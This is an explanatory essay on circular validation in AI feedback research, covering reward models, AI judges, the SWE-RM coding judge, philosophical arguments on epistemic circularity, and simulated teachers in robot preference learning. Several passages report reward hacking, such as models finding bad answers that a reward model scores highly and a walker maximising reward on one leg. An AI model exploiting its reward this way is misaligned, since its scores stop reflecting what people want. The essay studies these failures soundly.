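# Circular Validation in AI Feedback Research: When the Judge Is Trained and Scored on Known Answers

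## What AI feedback is and where its labels come from

AI feedback is a rating, preference or critique that one model produces and developers use to train or evaluate another model. It began as a cheap substitute for human feedback, which helped make chatbots such as ChatGPT useful but is expensive to collect. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, while one from a capable AI model costs less than a cent.

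That saving is worthwhile only if the cheap labels are good, and many papers report that they are. Often the evidence comes from mathematics, programming or simulated robotics, where a program can already compute the right answer. In some of these studies, the same program also supplied the labels used to train the AI judge, the labels used to test it, or the "human" opinions in the comparison. Such evidence may support the claim in the abstract, support only a narrower claim, or be circular, meaning that the support for the judge comes from the judge itself or from the source it learned to copy. To tell which, a reader needs the label provenance, which is the record of who or what produced the labels at each stage.

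### Preferences, rewards and judges

A preference label records which of two answers a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. One person asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so it is good to check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The label records that choice as one bit of information, which doesn't show whether the person liked the name, the caution or the extra length.

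The preferred answer in a comparison isn't necessarily correct. Lambert points out that it is often just the better of the two, and both can be wrong. Some requests have no correct answer. For example, he prints two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks the reader which is better.

A reward model turns many such labels into a score. Developers take a language model, fit it with a final layer that outputs a single number, and adjust it until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, ties the scores $r$ of two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the probability that a person given prompt $x$ prefers the first:

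$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give about 73%, as do scores of 102 and 101. Training lowers $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all the labeled pairs.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit the reward model to them. Finally, the model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates the labelers' preferences, so a model that drifts far enough from where it started will find bad answers that score well. A penalty limits this drift. Suppose a user writes that they are panicking about a presentation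 tomorrow. One reply briskly tells them to practice and stop overthinking, while another begins by acknowledging the stress. If labelers tend to pick the second kind of reply, the finished model becomes warmer, even on prompts that nobody labeled.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the same procedure with a model in place of the human labelers. The term comes from Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model receives two answers and a written principle (for instance, that answers should not encourage violence) and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Liu and colleagues write the model's preference as a probability $P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, which replaces the human one, and the question is how closely the two match. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting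 more labels averages out noise but does not reduce bias.

A judge is any model that scores or compares outputs, so a reward model is one kind of judge. Another kind is a general-purpose language model that needs only a prompt, with no special training. A well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench contains a user's question, two answers, and instructions to be impartial, ignore the order and length of the answers, explain the judgment, and end with a letter for the winner or for a tie. Researchers can report that letter as an evaluation result or use it as a preference label in RLAIF.

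Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks the model's answer, not from preferences. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20. A program extracts the final number from the response, compares it with 77, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code, the program runs unit tests, which compare a function's results with known correct ones. For example, a function for Fibonacci numbers must return 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10.

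### The oracle and the human target

An oracle is a program or answer key that returns the label researchers treat as correct. Examples include the number 77, the Fibonacci tests, and the reward that a simulator computes. The human target is the judgment of the people the judge would replace. For a sum of primes, the oracle's label and the human judgment are practically the same, which may be why papers so easily switch from one to the other.

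Code can pass all its unit tests and still not be what a reviewer wants. The sample Fibonacci function in Lambert's book passes every test and earns the full reward, but it computes each number by calling itself twice. It would make about 40 billion calls to get the fiftieth number, so a reviewer on a working project would probably send it back.

A study also needs to specify which humans its judge is meant to match. Liu, Shi and Sun ask whether a reward model should estimate an average preference, a subgroup's or an individual's, and PRISM exists because these preferences differ. A judge that matches paid labelers may well not match the maintainers of a software project.

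The word "preference" can obscure where labels come from, because its use in a paper doesn't prove that a person took part. Lambert notes that some researchers build "preference" pairs by taking a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. They use the same Bradley–Terry formula, and the result looks like any other reward model, even though nobody expressed a preference between the answers.

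*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning for language models, recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible, because an oracle program returns the same score every time, immediately and almost for free, and is harder to fool than a learned reward. AI judges are used where that isn't possible. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, describes tests as automatic but limited by their coverage and by the properties their rules capture. It includes AI judges for assessing open-ended quality and diagnosing complex failures. This is awkward because judges are most useful where they are hardest to check.

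### Four ways for an oracle to enter a study

An oracle can enter a study of an AI judge through:

1. the training labels, from which the judge learns;
2. the choice of method or settings, when researchers keep whichever version the oracle scores highest;
3. the test labels, against which they measure the finished judge;
4. the choice of tasks, when they pick tasks because an oracle happens to exist for them.

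The last is the easiest to overlook because tables of results don't show it. The book *What Broke & Why* is unusual in acknowledging that most of its tasks were chosen partly because they could be made verifiable.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) uses an oracle at all four points. The paper is about coding agents, language models that read a software repository, edit files and run commands until they have a patch for a reported problem. Researchers normally score the patch by running unit tests. Shum and colleagues wanted a judge that could score it by reading it, partly because the available tests are often poor. Some tests from real repositories are so specific that a correct fix can fail them, and a few are unrelated to the problem.

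They first ran three models on four public collections of programming tasks, which produced more than 400,000 recorded attempts, about 100,000 of them usable. The labels came from "fail-to-pass" tests, which fail on the broken code and should pass on the repaired code. An attempt that passed was labeled resolved, and any other was labeled unresolved, so the training data could not include problems without tests. The team also dropped every task that no attempt had solved, reasoning that such tasks typically have unfair tests or vague descriptions. This was sensible, but it presumably also removed some tasks that were merely hard.

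The judge is a 30-billion-parameter language model. It receives the log of an attempt and the finished patch, and must answer YES or NO to whether the assistant resolved the user's initial request. Its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. Every label it was trained on comes from test results, even though the question in the prompt is about what the user wanted.

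Shum and colleagues then chose the judge's settings by comparing different amounts of training data, ratios of resolved to unresolved attempts, data sources and log lengths. They measured each version on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 human-vetted programming tasks. They chose two resolved attempts for each unresolved one. They also let the judge read up to 256,000 tokens (word fragments), after finding that raising the limit from 32,000 increased the success rate from 67.4% to 74.4%. All these comparisons depend on knowing which attempts were right, and the tests supplied that too.

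The final test used the same 500 tasks. An agent tried each task 32 times, the judge picked the attempt it scored highest, and the unit tests determined whether that attempt succeeded. For one agent, the success rate rose from 51.6% with a single attempt to 62.0%. For a stronger agent, it rose from 67.0% to 74.6%. Tuning and testing on the same tasks probably inflates these figures a little, but it can hardly explain the whole gain, because the weaker agent's success rate stayed between 60.2% and 62.0% across all five ratios the team tried.

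The abstract presents feedback from reward models as working "without depending on unit test cases". This is true when the judge is in use, because it can score a new patch that nobody has tested. But tests supplied the labels used to train the judge and to measure its accuracy. Shum and colleagues expect that with enough data the judge learns a more accurate idea of correctness than its faulty training labels contain. They may be right. Humans vetted the benchmark, so its labels are somewhat better than the training labels, but wherever the judge is right and a test is wrong, the benchmark still counts it as an error by the judge. When the team used the judge to train an agent, adding its score to the test result worked best (54.8% success, against 51.8% with tests alone). The judge alone gave faster progress at first and then fell behind.

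### Three claims that papers run together

*SWE-RM* shows that the judge predicts the oracle. When one resolved and one unresolved attempt by the weaker agent are drawn at random from the benchmark, the finished judge scores the resolved one higher about 78% of the time. This ability is useful, and held-out oracle labels are the right evidence for it.

Agreement between a judge and people is a separate claim that needs labels from those people to support it. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of documentation guidelines for users of AI judges, lists correlation with human judgments as common evidence of validity. Even this agreement can mislead. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that scorers blind to the quality being assessed still reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

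The most ambitious claim is that a judge can stand in for people where no oracle exists. When the evidence comes from tasks that do have an oracle, the claim assumes that the judge's performance transfers to tasks without one. *LLJ Cards* warns that users frequently make this assumption, treating a judge as validated by earlier studies and using it on new tasks without checking it again. The Fibonacci function shows why a judge that predicts test results may still disagree with reviewers. Agreement with people on arithmetic is also weak evidence of agreement on goldfish poems, since on arithmetic the judge and the person may agree simply because each can work out the answer.

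A judge that is accurate on held-out comparisons can also be a poor training reward. Liu and colleagues explain in their statistical survey that this accuracy holds for the kind of answers in the data. Training then pushes the model toward whatever scores highest, which can include kinds of answers that were rare or missing in the data.

Researchers without an oracle often get their test labels from another model. For *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the developers needed a reward for open-ended answers in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam. Two models wrote the candidate answers, and a third labeled the better answer in each of 98,327 pairs. The report states that the developers compared the judge with model-made labels and have not validated it against human preferences in those languages. This disclosure keeps readers from mistaking the results for evidence about human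 preferences.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a more demanding check, in which researchers trained models against various judges and scored the results with a separate "gold-standard" judge. When the training judge did not reason at length before answering, its scores kept rising while the gold-standard scores began to fall. Held-out accuracy can miss this failure. But the gold-standard judge is also a language model, so human labels are still needed to check how closely its scores match the human target.

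## When validating a judge is circular

Checking one language model with another raises an old problem about evidence. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid wrote that if a man's honesty is in doubt, it would be ridiculous to settle the matter by asking him whether he is honest. Philosophers now call such an argument epistemically circular. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* defines it as one that defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from the same source. Some philosophers deny that this is always a fault. That disagreement matters for AI judges, because someone defending a judge could try to excuse a circular argument in the same way philosophers have for perception and memory.

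### Using a source to check itself

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that the senses are reliable. The obvious way is to compile a track record, but that requires using the senses. Suppose someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and you look and see it. You do this for a large sample of beliefs and find that, say, 97% were true. Using a camera instead doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photograph. You could not defend the argument's premises without relying on the senses, although the argument isn't circular in the logical sense, since "the senses are reliable" is not one of its premises.

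Jonathan Vogel's fuel gauge example illustrates the fault. In the version in Barnett's *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013), Roxanne has no idea whether her gauge works and no other way to learn how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full". She believes that the tank is full, notes that the gauge read "full", and infers that the reading was correct. She repeats this for ten days, then concludes from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable. Ten independently confirmed readings would be excellent evidence, because a broken gauge that picked one of five readings at random would have a $(1/5)^{10}$ chance of being right every time, or about one in ten million. Roxanne's record is worthless because she never compared the gauge with anything else. Philosophers call her procedure bootstrapping.

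Stewart Cohen generalized this worry as the problem of easy knowledge. If a source can give you knowledge before you know that it is reliable, you can use that knowledge to establish its reliability with almost no effort. *Davies on Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2014) discusses Cohen's story of a boy in a furniture shop who worries that a table that looks red may be white with red lights shining on it. His father can't reasonably dismiss the worry by reasoning that the table is red and therefore not white, since a white table under red lights would also look red. But if you must know that a source is reliable before you can learn anything from it, you need a second source to check the first, then a third to check the second, and so on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this regress to the ancient skeptics.

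In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum argues that an investigation that can't undermine a claim can't support it either, a principle that carries over well to experiments. In his example, a king wants to know whether a visiting jester is really a ladies' man, as rumored. He orders the jester to entertain the court with stories of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if he doesn't. The king will hear much the same stories either way, so they give him no reason to believe the rumor, even if they all happen to be true. Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation, because it could end by supporting the claim and the investigator knows beforehand that it can't end by undermining it. A reader of a validation study can apply the principle by asking which result would have counted against the judge.

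Some circular tests can be lost, though, and Barnett separates them from bootstrapping. He imagines an island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. Carol meets an islander, A, who is equally likely to be either, and asks him whether he is a knight. He could say no, so his yes gives her a little information:

$$P(\text{A is a knight} \mid \text{A says so}) = \frac{1 \times \frac12}{1 \times \frac12 + \frac12 \times \frac12} = \frac23$$

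Carol's confidence in A rises from a half to two thirds. Barnett calls this self-verification. If she had instead asked A whether another islander, B, was a knight, and B was also equally likely to be a knight or a fool, a yes would have raised her confidence in B to three quarters. A's answer about himself is weaker evidence because a fool can be wrong about himself only by claiming to be a knight.

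Even this small gain disappears if A might be a knave, who always answers wrongly and so also claims to be a knight. When all three types are equally likely, A's yes makes "knight" and "knave" more probable by the same amount, so Carol should still expect him to be right half the time.

A common check on AI judges is to show a judge the same two answers in both orders and see whether it picks the same one. A judge that favors whichever answer comes first will fail, but one that always favors the longer answer will pass every time. The check can therefore reveal position bias, but passing it doesn't rule out other systematic errors.

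### The case for tolerating some circularity

Alston thinks that a circular argument can justify its conclusion. If a belief based on how things look is justified as long as you have no strong reason to doubt it, you can be justified in believing that you see a goldfinch without first showing that your eyes are reliable. Many such beliefs can then together support the conclusion that your eyes are reliable. He grants that this will never persuade someone who doubts the senses, since that person will also doubt that you see a goldfinch. In a later passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he adds that the same could be said of gazing into a crystal ball, because if it is reliable, its record will show that it is. Since the same argument is available for every source, it doesn't help anyone tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

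Steup (2013), in *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, points out that nobody can argue for the reliability of memory without using memory. If all circularity were vicious, he thinks, we couldn't even have a good argument that a car is reliable. He considers it foolish to use a crystal ball to confirm itself, and dogmatic to believe a witness merely because he calls himself reliable. But he considers it benign for a critical listener to judge a witness's reliability from the witness's own long and detailed account. *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure* argues instead that epistemically circular arguments are always illegitimate, because their premises fail to pass any justification on to the conclusion. Barnett discusses Roxanne, who uses her fuel gauge's readings to argue that the gauge is reliable. According to Barnett, her argument fails before it reaches that conclusion, because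 she wasn't justified in believing what the gauge said about her fuel.

Deciding about AI judges doesn't require settling most of this dispute. Alston's defense covers only what he calls basic sources, those whose reliability can't be supported by any otherwise good argument without relying on the source itself. Perception may be a basic source, but a judge isn't, because researchers can ask people to assess the same answers, much as Roxanne could have put a dipstick in the tank. The defense also fails when there is good reason to doubt the source, as there is with judges, which are known to favor answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own output. The readers of validation studies are also often doubters, and Alston concedes that a circular argument can't persuade them.

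Researchers can check a judge for consistency without outside labels, much as a lawyer questions a witness. A judge that gives reasons for its verdicts can contradict itself, or it can prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A judge that passes these checks is consistent but may still be wrong.

The skeptics' regress also does not undermine a claim about agreement with people. If the claim is that a judge gives the verdicts that certain people would give, it is a claim about their verdicts, so nobody has to show that those people are right. They may be careless or change their minds, but asking them twice will measure how consistent they are.

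### Three kinds of validation

Studies that validate judges differ in how the evidence is related to the judge and to the claim:

- Self-certification: the judge's own output is part of the evidence for its accuracy.
- A shared source: the labels that test the judge come from the same oracle as the labels that trained it.
- An independent test with a wider claim: the test labels are independent of the judge, but the conclusion extends to tasks or people that the test didn't cover.

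Only self-certification is strictly circular. Its pure form is scoring a judge against its own verdicts, which always yields 100%. Researchers come close to this when they train a model to score higher with a judge and then report the higher scores as proof that the model improved. The experiments with a separate "gold-standard" judge showed how misleading such scores can be.

Self-certification can also be partial, as in what medicine calls incorporation bias. Researchers measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available verdict on who has the disease. Incorporation bias arises when the test's own result forms part of that standard. The Catalog of Bias, a reference work on errors in health research, gives the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). In some studies, the PSA result was among the criteria for deciding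 who had prostate cancer, which raised the test's apparent sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches. The bias occurs most often when the standard combines several tests, and it can be avoided by excluding the test under study from the standard.

Validating an AI judge can also be circular when researchers use a majority vote of several models as the correct label and the judge is one of the voters. Suppose there are three voters choosing between two labels, and the other two disagree on 40% of items. The judge casts the deciding vote on those items, so it always matches the majority. A judge that chooses at random will also match the majority on half of the remaining 60%, for a total of 70%. Researchers who expect a useless judge to score 50% will think it has learned something. Human labels have the same defect if the labelers saw the judge's verdict first and let it influence them.

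*SWE-RM* is an example of a shared source, because it used unit tests both to train its judge of software patches and to measure it. This isn't self-certification, since the judge could have scored badly on new attempts, and its success is real evidence about unit tests. Using the same result as evidence about what people want requires assuming that the tests agree with people, which the scores can't support. The study would then be circular in a looser sense, because the judge would be validated against the same source it learned to copy. If Roxanne installs a second fuel gauge and adjusts it until it matches the first, their agreement shows that her adjustments worked, but not how much fuel is in the tank. If the first gauge reads a quarter too high, so will the second, and correcting the second would make it look worse when compared with the first.

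Both uses of the evidence rely on the same labels but are meant to support different claims, so a paper's results section can be sound while its abstract is circular. This also means that outside information can remove the circularity. If a separate comparison shows that the oracle and people nearly always agree, a high oracle score becomes evidence about people.

Claiming more than an independent test covered is a different problem from circularity. Suppose people have compared a judge's verdicts with their own on everyday English chat, and its developers announce that it can evaluate legal advice. The developers are extrapolating, as anyone who learns from a sample must, and the question is whether they have good reason to think that evaluating legal advice resembles evaluating everyday chat.

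### Is every model judge circular?

Some critics would put every AI judge in the strictly circular group. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that a judge and the model it evaluates both produce propositions, which makes the justification "circular by construction". On their view, neither a stronger judge nor better calibration can help.

They focus mainly on agents, programs in which a language model calls tools and acts on the results. They argue that a claim gains warrant, the kind of support that makes it reasonable to believe, only from new observations or validated rules of inference. Their example is an agent with a tool called a "risk expert", which is another language model. When the agent asks about a task, the tool answers "High risk", and the software stores that answer alongside results from databases and sensors. The guess now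 has the same standing as an observation, which they call semantic laundering.

Their theorem assumes that such software treats the outputs of agents and tools as interchangeable and accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, even if the tool made it up. It also assumes that text written by a model can influence whether the system asserts a claim, hedges it or refuses to make it. Under these assumptions, one model's unsupported statement can count as support for another's, and they conclude that circular justification is inevitable.

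This is a fair warning about careless software, but it doesn't hold for judges in general. The error in the proof is inferring that two statements come from the same process because they are of the same type. Two witnesses to an accident both give testimony, but if the second confirms the first's account, the first isn't vouching for himself. Carol learned something about B from A's word, and how much she learned depended on how reliable she had reason to think A was. Two language models trained on much the same text may well share mistakes, and if they do, their agreement is worth little. We have to find that out by measuring how often they are wrong together, because the fact that both produce sentences doesn't establish it.

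Under the paper's own definitions, new observations add warrant, so human verdicts on the judge's test items should add it too. Yet the scheme that Romanchuk and Bondar recommend assigns weak warrant to anything a model generates, regardless of the model's record. A judge that had matched people on 95% of a random sample would rank no higher than one that nobody had tested. They do limit the theorem to systems that fail to distinguish tools that observe from tools that generate, and they describe the work as having no empirical part. The paper supports a sound bookkeeping rule, that a label made by a model should stay marked as one, but it gives no reason to reject a judge that researchers have checked against people.

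### What an oracle score implies about people

How much an oracle score reveals about agreement with people can be worked out exactly. Take a fixed set of items on which the judge $J$, the oracle $O$ and the people $H$ have each given a verdict. For a group of people, $H$ might be the majority view. Let $d(J,O)$ be the share of items on which judge and oracle disagree, and define $d(O,H)$ and $d(J,H)$ in the same way. Then

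$$|d(J,O) - d(O,H)| \;\le\; d(J,H) \;\le\; d(J,O) + d(O,H)$$

Whenever the judge and the people disagree on an item, the oracle must disagree with at least one of them. The number of items on which the judge and the people differ is therefore at most the number on which the judge differs from the oracle plus the number on which the people differ from it, which gives the upper limit. The lower limit follows from the same reasoning with the roles exchanged.

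In a hypothetical example, a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 items, and people disagree with the oracle on 300 of them. Developers then train the judge on the oracle's labels.

| Items out of 1,000 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge disagrees with oracle | 200 | 50 |
| People disagree with oracle | 300 | 300 |
| Judge disagrees with people | 150 | 250 to 350 |

The judge's oracle score has risen from 80% to 95%, which would look excellent in a paper, but its agreement with people has fallen from 85% to at most 75%, and possibly to 65%.

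For yes-or-no verdicts it is possible to see where the agreement went. If judge and people both reject the oracle's verdict on an item, they must agree with each other, since only one other verdict is available. Writing $s$ for the share of such items,

$$d(J,H) = d(J,O) + d(O,H) - 2s$$

Before training, $0.15 = 0.20 + 0.30 - 2s$, so $s = 0.175$. The judge therefore agreed with people in 175 of its 200 disagreements with the oracle. All 175 were scored as errors against the oracle, and training removed most of them. The trained judge disagrees with people on between 250 items, if it agrees with them in all 50 remaining disagreements with the oracle, and 350, if it agrees with them in none.

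The same training could also have improved a judge's agreement with people. Suppose a different judge had started with the same oracle score of 80% but disagreed with people on 400 items. Training would reduce that number to 350 or fewer. Both judges go from 80% to 95% on the oracle's test, so those two scores don't show which judge became more useful to people.

The calculation requires $d(O,H)$, the rate at which the oracle disagrees with people. For sums of primes, this rate is close to zero. If it were 2%, a judge that disagreed with the oracle on 5% of items would disagree with people on between 3% and 7%, and the oracle would be a good substitute for asking them. When the rate is high, making a judge agree more with the oracle eventually stops making it agree more with people, because a perfect copy of the oracle disagrees with people as often as the oracle does. Researchers can estimate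 the rate, with a margin of error, from a modest random sample of human labels.

The same inequality limits how closely any judge can agree with people who disagree with each other. If two groups of reviewers disagree on 20% of items, a judge's disagreement rates with the two groups must add up to at least 20%, so they can't both be 5% or lower.

All three rates must come from the same items. A judge's error rate on one benchmark can't be combined with a human disagreement rate from another, because the hard cases may differ. On tasks with no oracle, $d(J,O)$ doesn't exist, so the inequality gives no information. For example, a judge with a perfect oracle score on programming problems could agree with people about poems nearly always or hardly ever. Some statistical methods try to estimate a judge's accuracy without reference labels, but they need their own assumptions.

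### Calibrating with a stand-in signal

Physicists face the same gap between a test they can run and the thing they want to measure. When they build a new spectrometer, which separates light into its wavelengths, they may first check that it reproduces the known spectrum of hydrogen. If it does, they have more reason to trust it on a substance whose spectrum is unknown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lists such calibration among the standard ways to establish that a result is real. Calibration assumes that the known signal affects the instrument in the same way as the unknown one. Nobody disputes that assumption for hydrogen, but it was more contentious in the search for gravitational waves in the 1970s.

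Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, built detectors from large aluminum bars that were supposed to vibrate when a gravitational wave passed. In 1969 he claimed to be seeing about seven signals a day, according to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*. That was far more than theories of the universe seemed to allow. Six other experiments found nothing, and Weber criticized them all. The sociologist Harry Collins saw a circularity here that he called the experimenters' regress. Finding out whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth requires a good detector, but a good detector is one that gives the correct result, and nobody knows the correct result without knowing whether the waves are there.

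Collins accepted that the circle is sometimes easy to escape. He had also studied scientists struggling to build a new type of laser, who all agreed that it worked if it could vaporize concrete, so they had something close to an oracle. The people looking for gravitational waves did not, so Weber's critics made a substitute. They fed artificial pulses of known energy into their bars and showed that they could detect the pulses. Weber's method of analysis missed the pulses when they tried it, and Weber failed to detect them too.

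Collins (1985) argues in *Changing Order* that this apparently decisive calibration needn't have settled the dispute, because one could question whether the pulses mimic gravitational waves. Feiten relates that at least one physicist did, objecting that an electrostatic pulse acts on one end of the bar while a gravitational wave acts on all of it. That physicist tried to calibrate his own detector with a small rotating bar that would disturb it by gravity. Collins thinks Weber could have defended his results for longer by rejecting the electrostatic calibration, but denies having argued that the critics behaved irrationally. His point is that calibration settles a dispute only among people who already accept the substitute signal.

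The philosopher Allan Franklin, a co-author of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, replies that physicists can argue about whether a substitute is adequate and can establish that it is. Weber suggested that real waves might arrive in longer pulses than expected, which his method would be better at finding. His critics searched for longer pulses, ran his method on their own data, and exchanged data and programs with one another, but still found no waves. Weber's work had other problems, including a programming error that produced false matches between his two detectors, and a reported match between recordings made four hours apart. In the encyclopedia's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin adds that the case is unusual because the substitute is usually uncontroversial, and when it isn't, physicists work hard to justify it. The argument has continued since, and *Experimenter's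 regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) examines it in the case of the collider.

Franklin seems to have the stronger argument about Weber, since the critics tested several specific ways their artificial pulses might have misled them. But his reply offers little support to a researcher who has merely assumed that a substitute is adequate. In AI feedback research, problems with checkable answers are substitutes, as the artificial pulses were. A paper that uses such problems to validate a judge of open-ended writing needs an argument that whatever makes the judge right about the problems also makes it right about the writing.

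That argument is harder to make about AI judges than about gravitational wave detectors. Physicists could work out from Einstein's theory what a gravitational wave should do to a metal bar, but nobody has a comparable theory of why people prefer one poem to another. AI researchers do have a big advantage, though, because they can test a judge directly by asking people which poems they prefer and comparing their answers with the judge's. Weber's critics had no way to produce a real gravitational wave of known strength to test their detectors.

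## Robot learning with simulated human preferences

Asking people which robot behavior they prefer is slow, so robotics researchers often have a program answer instead. This program, called a scripted teacher, looks up the rewards that a simulator computed for two clips of a robot's behavior and labels the clip with the higher total as preferred. The same simulator then scores the trained robot. Researchers introduced this practice openly as a convenience, and there is a reasonable defense of it, but some later papers don't make clear whether their "human feedback" came from people.

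### From contractors to scripts

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the reward. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds on average. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, with a clip's total reward in place of an answer's score. Meanwhile, the agent trained to increase the reward the model predicted.

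The team also trained agents on synthetic labels, which always favored the clip with more true reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, they compared training on 700 human labels with training on 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels, and with ordinary training on the true reward. On some tasks, human labels worked better than the true reward, perhaps because people's choices gave the agent more guidance along the way.

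Christiano and colleagues scored these agents on the true reward. They explicitly assumed that if a reward function generates a person's preferences, an agent that learns those preferences should earn a high reward. They also considered goals with no reward function, which they called "the situation where our approach would be practically useful". For those goals, such as a backflip, they described the behavior in ordinary language and had a person judge the result.

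*PEBBLE* (2021) introduced a method that needs fewer labels, and many later papers use it as their baseline. A scripted teacher supplied all the labels for its benchmark results, including those on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In separate demonstrations, the researchers supplied the labels themselves. They used 200 labels to teach one simulated robot to wave a leg and 50 to teach another to do a backflip.

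In one of these demonstrations, a simulated walker trained on the benchmark's own reward earned the maximum score while using only one leg. The researchers used 200 human labels to get it to walk on both. A scripted teacher could not have taught this, because its preferences come from the same reward, which already gave the one-legged gait the maximum score.

### B-Pref and the case for simulated teachers

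Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, made the scripted teacher into a standard benchmark. Earlier studies had used a teacher that never made a mistake about the reward. Since people do make mistakes, B-Pref adds two settings, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to the Bradley–Terry formula. Its teacher chooses clip $\sigma^i$ over clip $\sigma^j$ with probability

$$P(\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s_t^i, a_t^i)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s_t^i, a_t^i)\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s_t^j, a_t^j)\big)}$$

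where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the robot's situation and action at step $t$, $r$ is the simulator's true reward and $H$ is the number of steps in a clip. Three more settings can then change the label.

| Setting | Human trait it imitates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$, rationality | Inconsistent choices | At 0 the choice is random; as $\beta$ grows, the clip with more reward always wins |
| $\gamma$, myopia | Remembering mainly the end of a clip | Below 1, early steps count for less |
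| $\epsilon$, mistakes | Pressing the wrong button | Reverses the label with this probability |
| $\delta_{\text{skip}}$ | Declining to choose between two bad clips | Drops the pair if neither clip earns this much |
| $\delta_{\text{equal}}$ | Calling a tie | Labels the clips equal if their totals differ by less than this |

The benchmark's inconsistent teacher has $\beta = 1$, which gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry probabilities. The myopic teacher has $\gamma = 0.9$, so in a 50-step clip the first step counts less than 1% as much as the last. The careless teacher reverses 10% of its labels. Lee and colleagues tested each departure separately, along with a perfect teacher, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks.

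They then scored each finished agent by its normalized return:

$$\text{normalized return} = \frac{\text{average return when learning from preferences}}{\text{average return when learning from the true reward}}$$

An agent that earns 900 points where ordinary training earns 1,000 scores 0.9. The return is a sum of $r$, so the reward function that produced the agent's training labels also determines this score. On the arm tasks, the measure is Meta-World's success rate.

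The teacher's judgments are based on the same reward in all five settings. A myopic or careless teacher misjudges that reward, but it doesn't penalize behavior for anything the reward leaves out. The one-legged walker would get a normalized return of about 1 whichever teacher had trained it.

The benchmark can still compare algorithms without circularity, because an algorithm can fail it. Both algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested often did badly with teachers that gave wrong labels. On the harder walking task, both learned more from a teacher that skipped pairs or called ties than from one that always chose. These results show how well an algorithm can recover a hidden reward from comparisons.

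Lee and colleagues say real human input would be ideal but too slow, and note that nobody has access to a person's true reward function. Testing two algorithms with six teachers on four tasks, with ten runs of each combination, takes 480 runs. At 1,000 labels per run and four seconds per label, people would need more than 500 hours. A scripted teacher also applies the same standard to every algorithm, and researchers can change one of its traits at a time, which they can't do with a person.

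This is a good defense of a claim such as "algorithm A recovers a reward from fewer comparisons than algorithm B". A researcher choosing an algorithm for use with people also has to assume that A would beat B on human labels, and testing that assumption requires human labels.

### The same algorithms with human labels

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) collected such labels for *Preference Transformer*. They doubted the usual formula, which weights every moment of a clip equally and bases each moment's reward only on the current situation, because people notice striking moments and are influenced by what they saw earlier. Their reward model uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to compute each moment's reward from what preceded it and to give each moment its own weight.

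The researchers labeled the data themselves because they worried that crowdworkers' labels would be noisy and preferred people who knew robotics. They labeled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per dataset, which usually took ten minutes or less and took one to two hours in the longest cases. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, their rules were to mark down a robot that had fallen over, even if it was closer to the goal. In the walking task, they were to mark down walking on one leg.

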